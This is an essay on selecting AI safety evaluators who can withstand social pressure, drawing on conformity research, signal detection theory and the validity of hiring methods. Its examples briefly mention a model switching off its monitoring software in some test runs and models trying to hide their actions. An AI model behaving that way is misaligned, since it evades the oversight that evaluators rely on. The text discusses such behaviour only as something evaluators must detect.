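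An AI safety researcher's expertise should make it easier to resist social pressure, judging by the nurses who recognised an overdose of Valium and refused to give it. But the researcher's colleagues are experts too, so their agreement is evidence that they are right, unlike the false answers in Asch's experiment.

The Bern experiment rewarded independence with a bonus for correct answers, but an evaluator's financial incentives probably discourage it. An evaluator with shares in the company may lose far more than the bonus if her finding delays a launch. Fischer and colleagues note that whistleblowing becomes more common when people receive a financial reward for it, which suggests that incentives affect such decisions. This doesn't establish how strongly shares discourage objections, and no experiment could ethically put that much of a participant's own money at risk.

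An official duty to object should help, since the students in Palermo had to decide for themselves that objecting was their business. Believing that objecting will work should help too. Bjørkelo and Bye cite a study by Miceli and colleagues in which employees who thought they had leverage were more likely to have reported wrongdoing. Perceived leverage predicted reporting better (odds ratio 2.34) than a proactive personality did (1.43). But the employees answered after the event, and those whose reports had succeeded may have remembered having more leverage than they felt at the time.

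Ambiguity may be the largest difference between these experiments and AI safety work. Asch's students could see which line was right, and the psychologist in Palermo announced that he would put his career before people's safety. An evaluator who finds that a model switched off its monitoring software in 3 of 40 runs has no evidence that clear. *Intervention against others' norm violations under ambiguity* (Baumert, 2020) reports that uncertainty about whether someone has broken a norm can strongly inhibit people from intervening. Some participants, however, accepted a cost to find out more and then made an informed decision about whether to intervene.

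A good evaluator does something similar when she repeats the 40 runs before deciding whether to object. Most experiments on conformity and obedience gave participants no chance to check anything, so these experiments could not distinguish someone who gives in from someone who would have investigated first.

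## Can a test tell independent judgement from stubbornness?

A test can tell independent judgement from stubbornness, but only if the group pressuring the person is sometimes right. Most conformity experiments count how often a person resists a group that is wrong. Someone who weighs the evidence each time scores high, and so does someone who always disagrees.

A single disagreement can't show whether a person is independent or anticonformist, but Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2019), in *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation*, describe a second trial that can. If an evaluator has called a model dangerous while her colleagues called it harmless, the tester next puts her with colleagues who also call it dangerous. An independent evaluator will still call the model dangerous, but an anticonformist will now call it harmless.

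Asch's experiment and the Bern replication included rounds in which the group was right. But the lines were so easy to compare that an anticonformist would have had to give a visibly false answer to disagree with the group. A useful test needs cases hard enough that a sensible person could choose either answer.

### Twenty rounds of each kind

Suppose a lab shows two candidates 40 sets of test records and asks, for each set, whether the model tried to hide its actions. Before the candidates answer, a group gives its own answer, which is wrong for 20 sets and right for the other 20, in random order.

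| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents when the group is wrong | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Dissents when the group is right | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct answers | 34 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

A test that counted only resistance to a wrong group would rate stubborn and independent candidates equally. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on noisy evidence, can separate them. It assumes that in each round the candidate forms an impression of how wrong the group is. Wrong groups look worse on average, but sometimes a right group looks bad or a wrong one looks fine. The theory models these impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong groups and one for right groups. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. A *d′* of 0 means that the candidate can't tell a wrong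 group from a right one, and at 2 the curves overlap fairly little.

The formula is:

*d′* = z(share of wrong groups she opposes) − z(share of right groups she opposes)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For candidate A, *d′* = z(0.8) − z(0.1) = 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. For candidate B, *d′* = z(0.8) − z(0.6) = 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6.

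The theory also separates this ability from the candidate's *threshold*, meaning how wrong the group has to look before she dissents. B has a much lower threshold than A and dissented in 28 rounds to A's 18. Telling a candidate to be more or less cautious can change her threshold, but it doesn't make her better at recognising when the group is wrong.

Forty rounds give only a rough measurement. The 95% interval for A's *d′* runs from about 1.1 to 3.1, and for B's from about −0.2 to 1.4. The test can distinguish candidates as different as these two, but it would rank similar candidates largely by chance.

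B may have a low *d′* because she enjoys contradicting people or because she is bad at reading test records. To find out which, the lab would need her answers to similar cases without a group. If she does as well alone as A does, the group's presence impairs her judgement.

### Experiments that separate the three responses

Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020), in *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, measured conformity, independence and anticonformity separately in experiments with 745 students in Germany. In one part, students chose between two answers to a difficult factual question or between two paintings. Asking the same question twice might make students repeat their first answer to be consistent, so the researchers predicted what each student would choose alone from their other choices. A student who prefers painting X to Z, and Z to Y, should prefer X to Y. The student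 then saw which of X and Y two other people had picked. Switching from the predicted choice to theirs counted as conformity, switching away from theirs as anticonformity, and never switching as independence.

In some sessions, an outsider looked at the group's choices and picked one person to receive a reward (€10 in this part of the study). In others, the person picked lost money. Students conformed more when being picked meant a loss. When it meant a reward, between 13% and 35% of them, depending on the task, clearly moved away from the others' choices. No such group appeared under the threat of a loss or when nobody was picked.

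The published version, *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward* (2025), compares the reward to a promotion and the loss to a layoff. A job interview resembles the reward condition because the employer picks one person out of a group. Some applicants may therefore dissent to be noticed and stop once they have the job, when standing out could harm them.

Mehrabian and Stefl's Conformity Scale gave some indication of who belonged to the minority. In the rewarded painting task, students one standard deviation above average on the scale had an 85% chance of being in the conformist group, compared with 49% for those one standard deviation below. In the other three comparisons, the relation had the same direction but was not statistically significant.

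Anticonformity may be rarer when a question has a right answer. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024) reports a similar online experiment with 174 students, who saw the choices of five other people instead of two. On factual questions, nearly everyone conformed strongly, and neither reward nor punishment changed this. Anticonformity occurred only when students chose paintings. Five matching answers are better evidence than two, which might explain why the rewarded minority did not reappear on factual questions.

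Dvorak and Fischbacher also warn that a person with unusual tastes can look like an anticonformist when she is just choosing what she likes. An evaluator with unusual expertise could be misread in the same way. If she is the only one in the room who understands a certain kind of cyberattack, she may disagree with her colleagues often and for good reasons, so a tester has to know both the correct answers and the group's answers.

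### When ignoring other people costs accuracy

Candidate A's results don't show whether she weighs what the group says or ignores it. In a test where the group is right exactly half the time, its answers contain no information, so ignoring them doesn't lower her score. Colleagues at work are usually better informed, so ignoring them could lead to mistakes.

In *The costs and benefits of memory conformity*, Jaeger, Lauris and colleagues (2011) calculated how much a good adviser can improve someone's accuracy. A person who answers 69% of questions correctly in a memory test (a *d′* of 1.0) could answer 78% correctly (a *d′* of 1.53) by making the best possible use of an adviser who is right 75% of the time. In their experiment, 21 students had to recognise words they had seen earlier, with hints from two invented students, one right 75% of the time and the other 50%. Nobody told the participants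 how reliable each source was, and both influenced them to a similar extent. The better source improved their accuracy and the random one did not measurably reduce it, apparently because people relied on the hints only when they were unsure of their own memory.

Following others does not always help, however. In the face-memory experiment by Deuker and colleagues, participants who sat together were right 68.1% of the time before seeing the others' answers and 68.2% afterwards, because some changes of mind helped and others hurt. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues note in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* that copying a group helps if it faces the same task and does harm if it faces a different one. Their participants adjusted to information about whether the task was the same. An evaluator should likewise give more weight to colleagues who examined the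 same records than to colleagues who worked on last year's model.

The best direct evidence on people who ignore others comes from *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021). In the study, 144 American students guessed which of two states a computer was in. Each student first received a private hint that was right 70% of the time and made a guess. The computer might then change state, and the student guessed again after choosing to see either a new private hint or the first guesses of the eight others in the group. Following the majority was right 82% of the time when the state rarely changed, which made the others' guesses the better choice, but only 58% of the time when it changed often, which made the private hint better.

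Every student played 48 rounds under each of two conditions, one favouring private hints and one favouring the others' guesses. When Duffy and colleagues scored each condition separately, 47.9% of students seemed to choose perfectly between the two sources. When they combined the conditions, the figure fell to 21.5%. Seventeen students chose the same source in all 96 rounds, which made them look perfectly rational in one condition and perfectly irrational in the other. A lab that tests candidates only against mistaken groups would likewise mistake stubbornness for independent judgement.

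About 19% of the students were "lone wolves", who chose private hints at least three quarters of the time, and about 17% were "herd animals", who chose the others' guesses at least that often. The lone wolves did worst, losing 20% of the difference between the worst and best possible earnings, compared with 14% for herd animals and 6% for everyone else. Their preference for private hints explains only part of this, since always choosing them should pay about as well as never choosing them. Lone wolves were also more likely than others to act against the information they had chosen.

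People in other experiments have also tended to ignore others too much. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments in which players had a private hint and could see earlier players' choices. When players would have done best to follow the others against their own hint, they earned only 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than by guessing. Duffy and colleagues cite a later analysis that confirmed the tendency but found it weaker. In *The neural underpinnings of an optimal exploitation of social information under uncertainty*, most of the 29 players gave other people's answers too little weight, as did the students who took BEAST.

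Like BEAST, these experiments leave open whether someone who uses other people's judgements well can also withstand an annoyed manager.

### Open-mindedness, calibration and forecasting

A lab could also measure the quality of a candidate's judgement directly. *Actively open-minded thinking*, an idea developed by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, means looking for evidence against one's own view and giving it fair weight. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about, for example, whether people should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence, or whether changing one's mind is a sign of weakness. In 2013, Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers found that people with higher scores collected more information before making an estimate, which made their estimates more accurate.

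*Calibration* is the match between confidence and results. If a well-calibrated evaluator is 70% sure of each of ten findings, about seven should hold up. But someone who knows that 5% of models are dangerous could say "5%" about every model and be perfectly calibrated without identifying any dangerous ones. Forecasting researchers therefore often use the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Because calibration is one component of the Brier score, the two would be correlated partly by definition.

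The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Philip Tetlock, gave probabilities for events in world politics and updated them as news came in. In 2015, Mellers and her colleagues published results for 743 forecasters and 199 events. These were the correlations with accuracy:

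| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Abstract reasoning test | 0.23 |
| How often the person updated forecasts | 0.49 |

At a correlation of 0.10, about 53% of people with above-average open-mindedness would be above average in accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The volunteers were unusually intelligent and probably unusually open-minded, which would lower the first two correlations, but a lab's applicants would be a similarly narrow group. The third correlation arises partly because forecasters who update more often can use more recent news.

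Past accuracy was a much better guide than any questionnaire. Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. Each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them stayed at that level the following year. Not all of this consistency came from the individuals, because the project had teamed them together, which helped them.

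The tournaments did not test resistance to social pressure. Team members saw each other's reasoning, so they faced informational influence, but the scoring rewarded only accuracy and nobody's career depended on agreeing with a manager. No one seems to have checked whether open-minded or well-calibrated people hold out better against a group that insists on a wrong answer. Open-minded people might yield more if they treat a colleague's annoyance as a sign that they have missed something. Measures of open-mindedness and calibration could complement a test of resistance, but they can't replace it.

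### The evaluator who blocks every release

An evaluator who objects to every release will never miss a dangerous model, but will also object to every safe one. Suppose a lab's staff want to release 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Suppose also that candidates A and B do as well at work as they did in the test, which is optimistic.

| Evaluator | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held up | Chance that a model she objects to is dangerous |
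|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| B | 1 | 57 | 7% |
| Objects to everything | 0 | 95 | 5% |

Each false alarm delays a useful product, takes up staff time and makes the next warning less informative. If an evaluator objects to everything, the lab learns nothing from her objections. When A objects, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to stop and look. When B objects, it rises only to 7%. Her colleagues would be reasonable to take little notice, and they would then ignore her four correct warnings along with the 57 false ones.

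Missing a dangerous model may be far worse than delaying a safe one, which is a good argument for some over-warning. If a miss is more than about 86 times as bad as a needless delay, the lab would be better off with the evaluator who blocks everything than with A as she is now.

But A can lower her threshold. With the same *d′*, she could catch 95% of dangerous models by holding up about 30 safe ones, which does less harm overall than blocking everything unless a miss is more than about 260 times as bad as a delay. If the stakes are even higher, she can catch 99% by holding up about 55 safe models, still fewer than B holds up to catch 80%. When the stakes are high, the lab should therefore ask a discerning evaluator to be more cautious rather than hire someone who can't tell dangerous models from safe ones. If no achievable miss rate is acceptable, the lab should stop releasing models, and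 it doesn't need an evaluator to make that decision.

Habitual opposition may still have some use in a group. *The impact of anticonformity on the diffusion of innovation* (2025) argues that anticonformity can counterbalance a strong majority and prevent a rigid consensus. A lab could get much of this benefit without hiring habitual contrarians by assigning a different person to argue against each launch.

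The right threshold also depends on what an objection leads to. If it leads only to a second set of 40 test runs, a false alarm may waste a day, and an evaluator should raise even faint doubts. If it cancels a launch, she needs much stronger evidence. A candidate who asks for more tests at the first odd result but rarely demands a cancellation may look inconsistent to an interviewer, although she is using two sensible thresholds.

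## Which hiring methods could assess it, and how easily are they faked?

A live simulation is probably the best way to assess applicants' independence, because it lets an employer watch them under pressure instead of asking them about it. But nobody has shown that a simulation, or any other hiring method, predicts who will report unwelcome findings at work. The published figures mostly describe how well these methods predict supervisors' ratings of general performance, and supervisors often mark down people who challenge them.

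### What each method would ask

In *personality questionnaires*, applicants rate how well statements such as "I find it hard to tell a friend she is wrong" describe them. *Integrity tests* are similar but cover dishonesty and rule-breaking, such as whether it is acceptable to sign off on an inspection that nobody carried out. These tests might screen out people who would falsify a report, but on many of the questions, answers that favor obeying rules score higher, and an evaluator may have to defy the person who makes the rules.

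A *situational judgement test* describes a problem at work and offers several responses. The lab might ask what an evaluator should do if her manager moves her most worrying finding to an appendix the night before a launch. Some tests ask for the best response, and others ask what the applicant would do. Either way, the applicant only has to recognise the admirable answer, as most people did in Palermo when they predicted their own behaviour.

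In a *structured interview*, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and rate the answers on a fixed scale. They could ask an applicant about a time when her results contradicted what her team wanted, then ask what evidence she had, whom she told and how it turned out. They should also ask about a time when she held out against her colleagues and was wrong, because an applicant who can describe only the times she was right may not notice her mistakes.

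A *biographical data* form, or biodata, asks factual questions about an applicant's past, such as whether she has ever requested a correction to her own published results. Employers with many staff can score the answers empirically, by finding which ones distinguish their good performers from the rest. An AI lab probably has too few evaluators to do this reliably, so experts would have to decide which answers deserve points.

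In a *reference check*, a lab could ask a former colleague to describe a time when the applicant told them something they did not want to hear. But applicants usually choose their referees, and a former manager may remember a justified objection as obstruction.

In a *live simulation*, the applicant does a piece of the job while assessors watch. Employers often combine several such exercises in an *assessment centre*, which may last a day or more.

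### How well the methods predict general performance

The standard estimates come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). The same researchers updated some of them in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column gives the validity that an employer could expect to exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

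| Method | Average validity | Lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Biodata, scored empirically | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Assessment centre | 0.29, later raised to 0.33 | 0.17 (before the revision) |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Situational judgement test | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Biodata, scored by experts | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Personality questionnaire about behaviour at work | 0.12 to 0.25, depending on the trait | 0.02 to 0.25 |
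| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| General personality questionnaire | 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the trait | −0.08 to 0.02 |

Reference checks are missing from this comparison. An influential 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of reference checks at 0.26, but many of the summary's other figures later turned out to be too high.

The estimates fell mainly because researchers had used one correction too freely. When an employer hires only high scorers, its staff all have similar scores, so a test looks less useful among them than it was among the applicants. Researchers correct for this narrowing. But about 80% of studies tested existing staff hired by other means, whose scores had usually narrowed very little, so applying the full correction inflated the results. The new estimate for structured interviews is 0.42, down from 0.51.

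The figure for assessment centres later rose because of a change in a different correction, the one for noise in supervisors' ratings. Employers use these centres mostly to choose managers, and ratings of managers have a reliability of only about 0.46, not the 0.60 the researchers had assumed. Correcting a correlation of 0.225 for this noise gives 0.225/√0.60 = 0.29 with the old assumption and 0.225/√0.46 = 0.33 with the new one.

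Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) reject the new ranking in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, arguing that it compares figures corrected for narrowing with uncorrected ones, and that it compares methods such as interviews with traits such as conscientiousness. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply that most of the criticisms do not depend on how they handled narrowing. The figure for interviews may still be too high. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us?* (2024), a newer meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people found that interviews explain 9% of the variation in job performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.30.

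The criticism about methods and traits matters for an AI lab because an interview is only a way of asking questions, and one about dissent may be less valid than the average interview. Even for general performance, the validity of structured interviews ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across most settings.

### Supervisors may mark down the people a lab wants

*Selection tests work better than we think they do* describes job performance ratings as the primary criterion for judging hiring methods. If supervisors dislike dissent, a method that finds dissenters will look bad by this criterion.

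There is good evidence that managers often dislike being challenged. Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises three studies by the management researcher Ethan Burris. A survey covering 281 restaurants found that people who defended existing policies got better ratings, while those who challenged them were more often rated as poor performers. The challengers might have been worse at their jobs, but in an experiment, 45 managers and business students read about an employee who either challenged or supported a policy, and they rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer. Challengers also got lower ratings in an experiment with 51 student teams.

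*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that employees who offered ideas for improvement tended to perform better, while those who pointed out harmful practices or problems tended to perform worse. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) explains that pointing out harm may be riskier because it provokes defensiveness, which makes the speaker's good intentions harder to see. Evaluators mostly point out harms and problems.

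Suppose a test correlates at 0.3 with reporting unwelcome findings, and reporting them correlates at −0.2 with supervisors' ratings. If the test has no other connection with the ratings, its correlation with them will be 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06. A lab that used the ratings to evaluate the test would reject it, even though it helps predict who will report unwelcome findings.

Agreeable people get slightly better performance ratings, with a validity of 0.19 when questionnaires ask about behaviour at work. But they also gave stronger shocks on the French game show and were readier to praise dull cartoons. An employer who relied on that validity figure to fill an oversight role could therefore select people who are more likely to give in to social pressure.

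Supervisors do not always penalise dissent. *Regulatory Fit Demonstrates That Prohibitive Voice Does Not Lead to Low Performance Evaluation* (Yang, 2020) compared how often 372 employees of a Chinese bank said they pointed out problems with their supervisors' ratings of how well they prevented risks. The link between the two was more positive when employee and supervisor attached similar importance to avoiding harm. A safety team's own manager may therefore judge dissent more fairly than a product manager would. However, the ratings covered risk prevention specifically, not performance in general.

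A test usually predicts an outcome better when the two measure the same thing, as *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023) discusses. The lab should therefore compare test scores with how people handled unwelcome findings. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* points out that employees and their managers can disagree about how much the employee speaks up, so the lab shouldn't rely on one person's impression.

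### How much applicants exaggerate

Applicants describe themselves more favourably than people with nothing to gain. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies comparing the two groups. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, so the average applicant appeared more conscientious than about 67% of non-applicants. The gaps were only 0.11 for extraversion and 0.13 for openness, but they varied by job. Applicants for sales jobs, for example, seemed to exaggerate the traits they thought a salesperson needs.

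Applicants and non-applicants may differ in other ways, so studies are more convincing if they test the same people both when they are applying for a job and when they are not. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 such studies and also found moderately higher scores when people were applying.

Exaggeration changes how applicants rank only if some exaggerate more than others. *Do applicants fake?* asked applicants to retake a test honestly after they had applied, and found that only 30% to 50% of them had raised their scores. Suppose 30% of a lab's applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. If the lab hires the top 10%, about 70% of the people it hires will be exaggerators.

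Two meta-analyses from 2025 estimate how much faking reduces the validity of personality tests. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found a validity of 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when a job was at stake, in studies matched for comparison. In its larger set of unmatched studies, validity fell less, from 0.17 to 0.13. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) compared 80 pairs of samples and found that tests kept 64% to 72% of their validity when people had a reason to fake.

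In the experiments on yielding, a correlation of 0.2 was a fair estimate for the best personality traits, but hardly any participants were applying for a job. If faking weakens a test of resistance to the same degree, the correlation among applicants would be between 0.09 and 0.14. Of the applicants who scored above average on such a test, 53% or 54% would resist more than average, compared with 50% by chance.

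*Forced-choice* questionnaires make exaggeration harder by asking applicants which of two equally flattering statements describes them better, such as "I finish what I start" or "I tell people when I think they are wrong." Cao and Drasgow's *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) found that scores on such tests rose by only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes were high, but rose more on traits relevant to the job. An applicant who has read that the lab wants people who challenge decisions will know which statement to pick.

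Forced choice can also make it harder to compare people. In the simplest versions, every point for one trait is a point lost for another, so everyone has the same total. Someone who is very assertive but even more conscientious could score lower on assertiveness than someone who is timid and even less conscientious than they are assertive. *It's All Relative*, which compared forced-choice and ordinary questionnaires in 49 samples, found that this problem varies considerably between tests.

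### Applicants with a language model

An applicant can now ask an AI model what an employer wants to hear. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper, an AI writing tool, on two personality tests, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. The more advanced models could outscore most people, even on a forced-choice test. Current models are far more capable, so the results probably understate how well an applicant could fake a test with one now.

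Such studies show that applicants can cheat on the tests, but not how many do or how much cheating affects who gets hired. Still, a lab would be unwise to rely on any test taken at home, including ability tests, which were once hard to fake because applicants had to know the answers.

Applicants can prepare with a model even if supervision stops them from using one during the test. An applicant could invent a story about challenging her manager and have a model question her until she could answer without hesitating. Interviewers can ask for details that a former colleague could confirm, such as who attended the meeting and what changed afterwards. The lab would need the applicant's permission to check these details, and previous employers may have required both the applicant and the colleague to keep them confidential.

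Even an honest applicant can disagree for show, as some students did in the German experiments when standing out could earn them a reward. If the job advert asks for people who challenge authority, she may challenge the interviewers at every opportunity. A lab can avoid encouraging this by giving credit for correct judgements but not for disagreement itself.

### Police officers, doctors and pilots

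Some employers already look for something similar. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists courage as one of three values in its recruitment and promotion framework, which police forces use to write interview questions. A candidate might describe how she challenged a colleague's conduct. These questions have the same weaknesses as any others about past dissent, since applicants can read the framework and prepare a suitable story.

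For about ten years, until the 2023 intake, medical graduates in the UK took a situational judgement test that helped determine where they would first work. Some scenarios involved colleagues who behaved unprofessionally or put patients at risk, and experts decided in advance which responses were best. The test could show whether a new doctor knew she should raise a concern, but not whether she would raise it in front of a consultant who decides her next job.

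Aviation comes closest to observing resistance to social pressure directly. NOTECHS, a European system for rating pilots' non-technical skills, covers the use of authority and assertiveness, which examiners can observe in a flight simulator. Airlines mostly use such ratings to train and check pilots they already employ. No published study seems to show that people who do well on any of these police, medical or aviation measures later report more problems.

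### A simulation with flawed and sound cases

An AI lab could build its own exercise by giving candidates a flawed safety case for an invented model. For example, the conclusion might be that the model cannot break into computer networks because it failed all 60 hacking tasks. But the test log shows that the software stopped every run after ten minutes, and even the easiest task takes a skilled person an hour, so the tests do not support the conclusion, though it may be true.

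The candidate reads the case alone. She writes down how likely it is that the evidence supports release, gives her reasons, and submits both as final. She then meets three assessors who play a release manager, a senior researcher and a product lead. They all say the case is fine, mention waiting customers, and suggest moving her concern to a later report. Their script must contain no new evidence about the hacking tests.

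After the meeting she writes a recommendation that the three will see and a private judgement that they won't. If she still thinks the tests were inadequate but leaves this out of her recommendation, she has probably yielded to normative influence. If her private view has changed as well, the assessors may have persuaded her. The agreement of three experts is some evidence, so a small private shift is reasonable. The lab should therefore score whether she reports the flaw, rather than whether she feels as sure as before.

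In another case, the assessors press for approval just as hard, but the tests ran for long enough and the argument is sound, so the candidate should agree. The lab could score her recommendations as follows.

| Points | Flawed case | Sound case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | States the flaw and why it matters for release | Approves |
| 1 | Mentions the flaw but plays it down | Approves with conditions that the evidence does not justify |
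| 0 | Leaves the flaw out | Objects |

Someone who always objects or always approves gets 2 points out of 4. Only a candidate who can tell the cases apart gets 4. The middle row is for partial yielding, which some of Asch's students showed. Asking for a test that would settle the question, such as a longer run in this example, should count as stating the flaw.

A candidate who never noticed the ten-minute limit has no objection to defend in the meeting. The lab should count this against her technical ability and leave the case out when it measures her resistance to pressure. The flaws should therefore be fairly easy to find but open to argument. Volunteers could try the cases first to check that about half of those who find each flaw keep objecting under pressure.

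One flawed case and one sound case would not give a stable score. The diary study of everyday wrongdoing suggests a reliability of about 0.30 for a single case. If one case has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar cases has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Flawed cases | Reliability if one case has 0.30 | Reliability if one case has 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
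| 10 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Six flawed cases would be a sensible minimum, mixed with six sound ones so that candidates can't assume a case is flawed. At 25 minutes each, the twelve would take five hours, which is practical only for finalists. If a candidate misses two of the flaws, the reliability of her resistance score falls from 0.72 to 0.63. Both figures assume that a single case has a reliability of 0.30, an estimate from a very different setting, so the lab would have to measure the reliability of its own cases.

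If everyone wanted the model approved in all twelve meetings, the candidate would also realize what was being tested. In some meetings the assessors should have no view, and in others they should press her to block a safe model. Those last meetings would also show whether she can resist a team that is more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

### What staged pressure leaves out

Sackett and colleagues distinguish *maximum* performance, which people show when they are watched for a short time, from *typical* performance over a longer period. A simulation measures maximum performance. A candidate who gives in during the exercise will probably give in at work too, but one who holds out for an afternoon may still give in after two years of product launches. The simulation also leaves out some pressures of the job, because the candidate isn't opposing friends or lowering the value of her own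 shares when she objects.

A candidate faces one real pressure during the assessment, because the assessors can refuse her the job. But how she responds depends on what she thinks the lab wants. She will give way if she thinks it wants team players and object if she thinks it wants rebels, and neither reaction is much evidence of how she would treat colleagues after she is hired.

The lab could make the exercise more realistic by falsely telling the candidate that the model exists, that the assessors are her future teammates and that the launch is tomorrow. This would be a poor way to begin a job that depends on trust, and the few people who apply for such work would soon learn of the trick. Rejected applicants would also have gone through a stressful deception, and unlike volunteers in an experiment, they would not have agreed to take part in research.

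It would be better for the lab to tell candidates that the assessors are acting, that some cases are sound and that points depend on accuracy. Candidates still won't know which cases are flawed, so they gain nothing by disagreeing for show. The drawback is that they will probably feel less pressure than if they were convincingly deceived, so more of them will hold out. The lab could compensate by using flaws that are easier to explain away.

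### Fairness and the law

Average scores on many hiring tests differ between groups. White Americans score higher on average than Black Americans by 0.10 standard deviations on integrity tests, 0.23 in structured interviews and 0.52 in assessment centres, according to Sackett and colleagues. If a lab set each test's pass mark so that 20% of White applicants passed, and scores followed bell curves of equal width, about 17% of Black applicants would pass the integrity test, 14% the interview and 9% the assessment centre. Nobody knows how large the gap would be in a simulation of dissent, so the lab would have to measure it.

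US civil rights law can forbid a test that rejects far more people from one racial group, even if the employer did not intend this, unless the employer shows that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat it as a warning sign if a group's pass rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. In this example the threshold would be 16%, so the interview and the assessment centre would both fall below it. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but his order did not change the statute, and rejected applicants can still sue under it.

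To show that a test is job-related, an employer needs evidence for the conclusions it draws from the scores, as Fisher et al. (2020) discuss in *A Critical Examination of Content Validity Evidence and Personality Testing*. Under the 1978 guidelines, a close resemblance between the test and the work counts as evidence, but not for tests that claim to measure traits such as personality or judgement. It would therefore be legally safer for the lab to describe its simulation as reviewing and defending a safety case than as a test of courage. Low social anxiety was associated with moral courage in the study of award winners, but a questionnaire that can diagnose an anxiety disorder may count as a medical examination, which US disability law forbids before a job offer.

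Questions about past dissent can be unfair to people for whom speaking up was riskier. Many technology companies employ foreign workers in the US on H-1B visas, and a worker who loses such a job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. She may have kept quiet about a problem that a citizen with savings would have reported, and would then have less to say in an interview. Interviewers could ask what she noticed and whom she told privately, and give credit for careful judgement even if she never confronted anyone.

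Culture can have a similar effect in the simulation. A candidate who learned that contradicting a senior person in public is rude may say little in the meeting, then describe the flaw precisely in her written recommendation. For most oversight roles, a written objection may be enough. The lab can allow for this by having people who did not attend the meeting score the recommendation without knowing who wrote it. If the job requires objecting aloud in front of executives, the lab should tell candidates in advance and let them practise.

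## What happened when auditors and bank supervisors sought independent people?

Auditors and bank supervisors have wanted independent-minded staff for decades, but neither profession has shown that hiring such people leads to better audits or safer banks. The standard questionnaire for auditors only weakly predicts what they do, and their superiors tend to rate them lower when a reasonable suspicion proves unfounded. In 2009 an adviser told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to hire people who would challenge the prevailing view. Three years later the bank dismissed an examiner who had challenged her superiors, though it denies that this was the reason.

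An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, and a bank examiner checks whether a bank is sound and follows the rules. Both may spend months among the people they judge, and most of their disputes are over ambiguous cases rather than plain fraud. In these respects, their work resembles an AI evaluator's more closely than a conformity experiment does.

### Hurtt's professional skepticism scale

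International standards require auditors to show *professional skepticism*, which means questioning what clients tell them and assessing evidence critically. In 2010 the American accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published a questionnaire that measures it as a trait. People rate 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so total scores run from 30 to 180. The examples below come from *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009).

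| Characteristic | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning mind | 3 | "I frequently question things that I see or hear" |
| Suspension of judgement | 5 | "I take my time when making decisions" |
| Search for knowledge | 6 | "I think that learning is exciting" |
| Interpersonal understanding | 5 | "I like to understand the reason for other peoples' behavior" |
| Self-confidence | 5 | "I have confidence in myself" |
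| Self-determination | 6 | "It is easy for other people to convince me" (agreeing lowers the score) |

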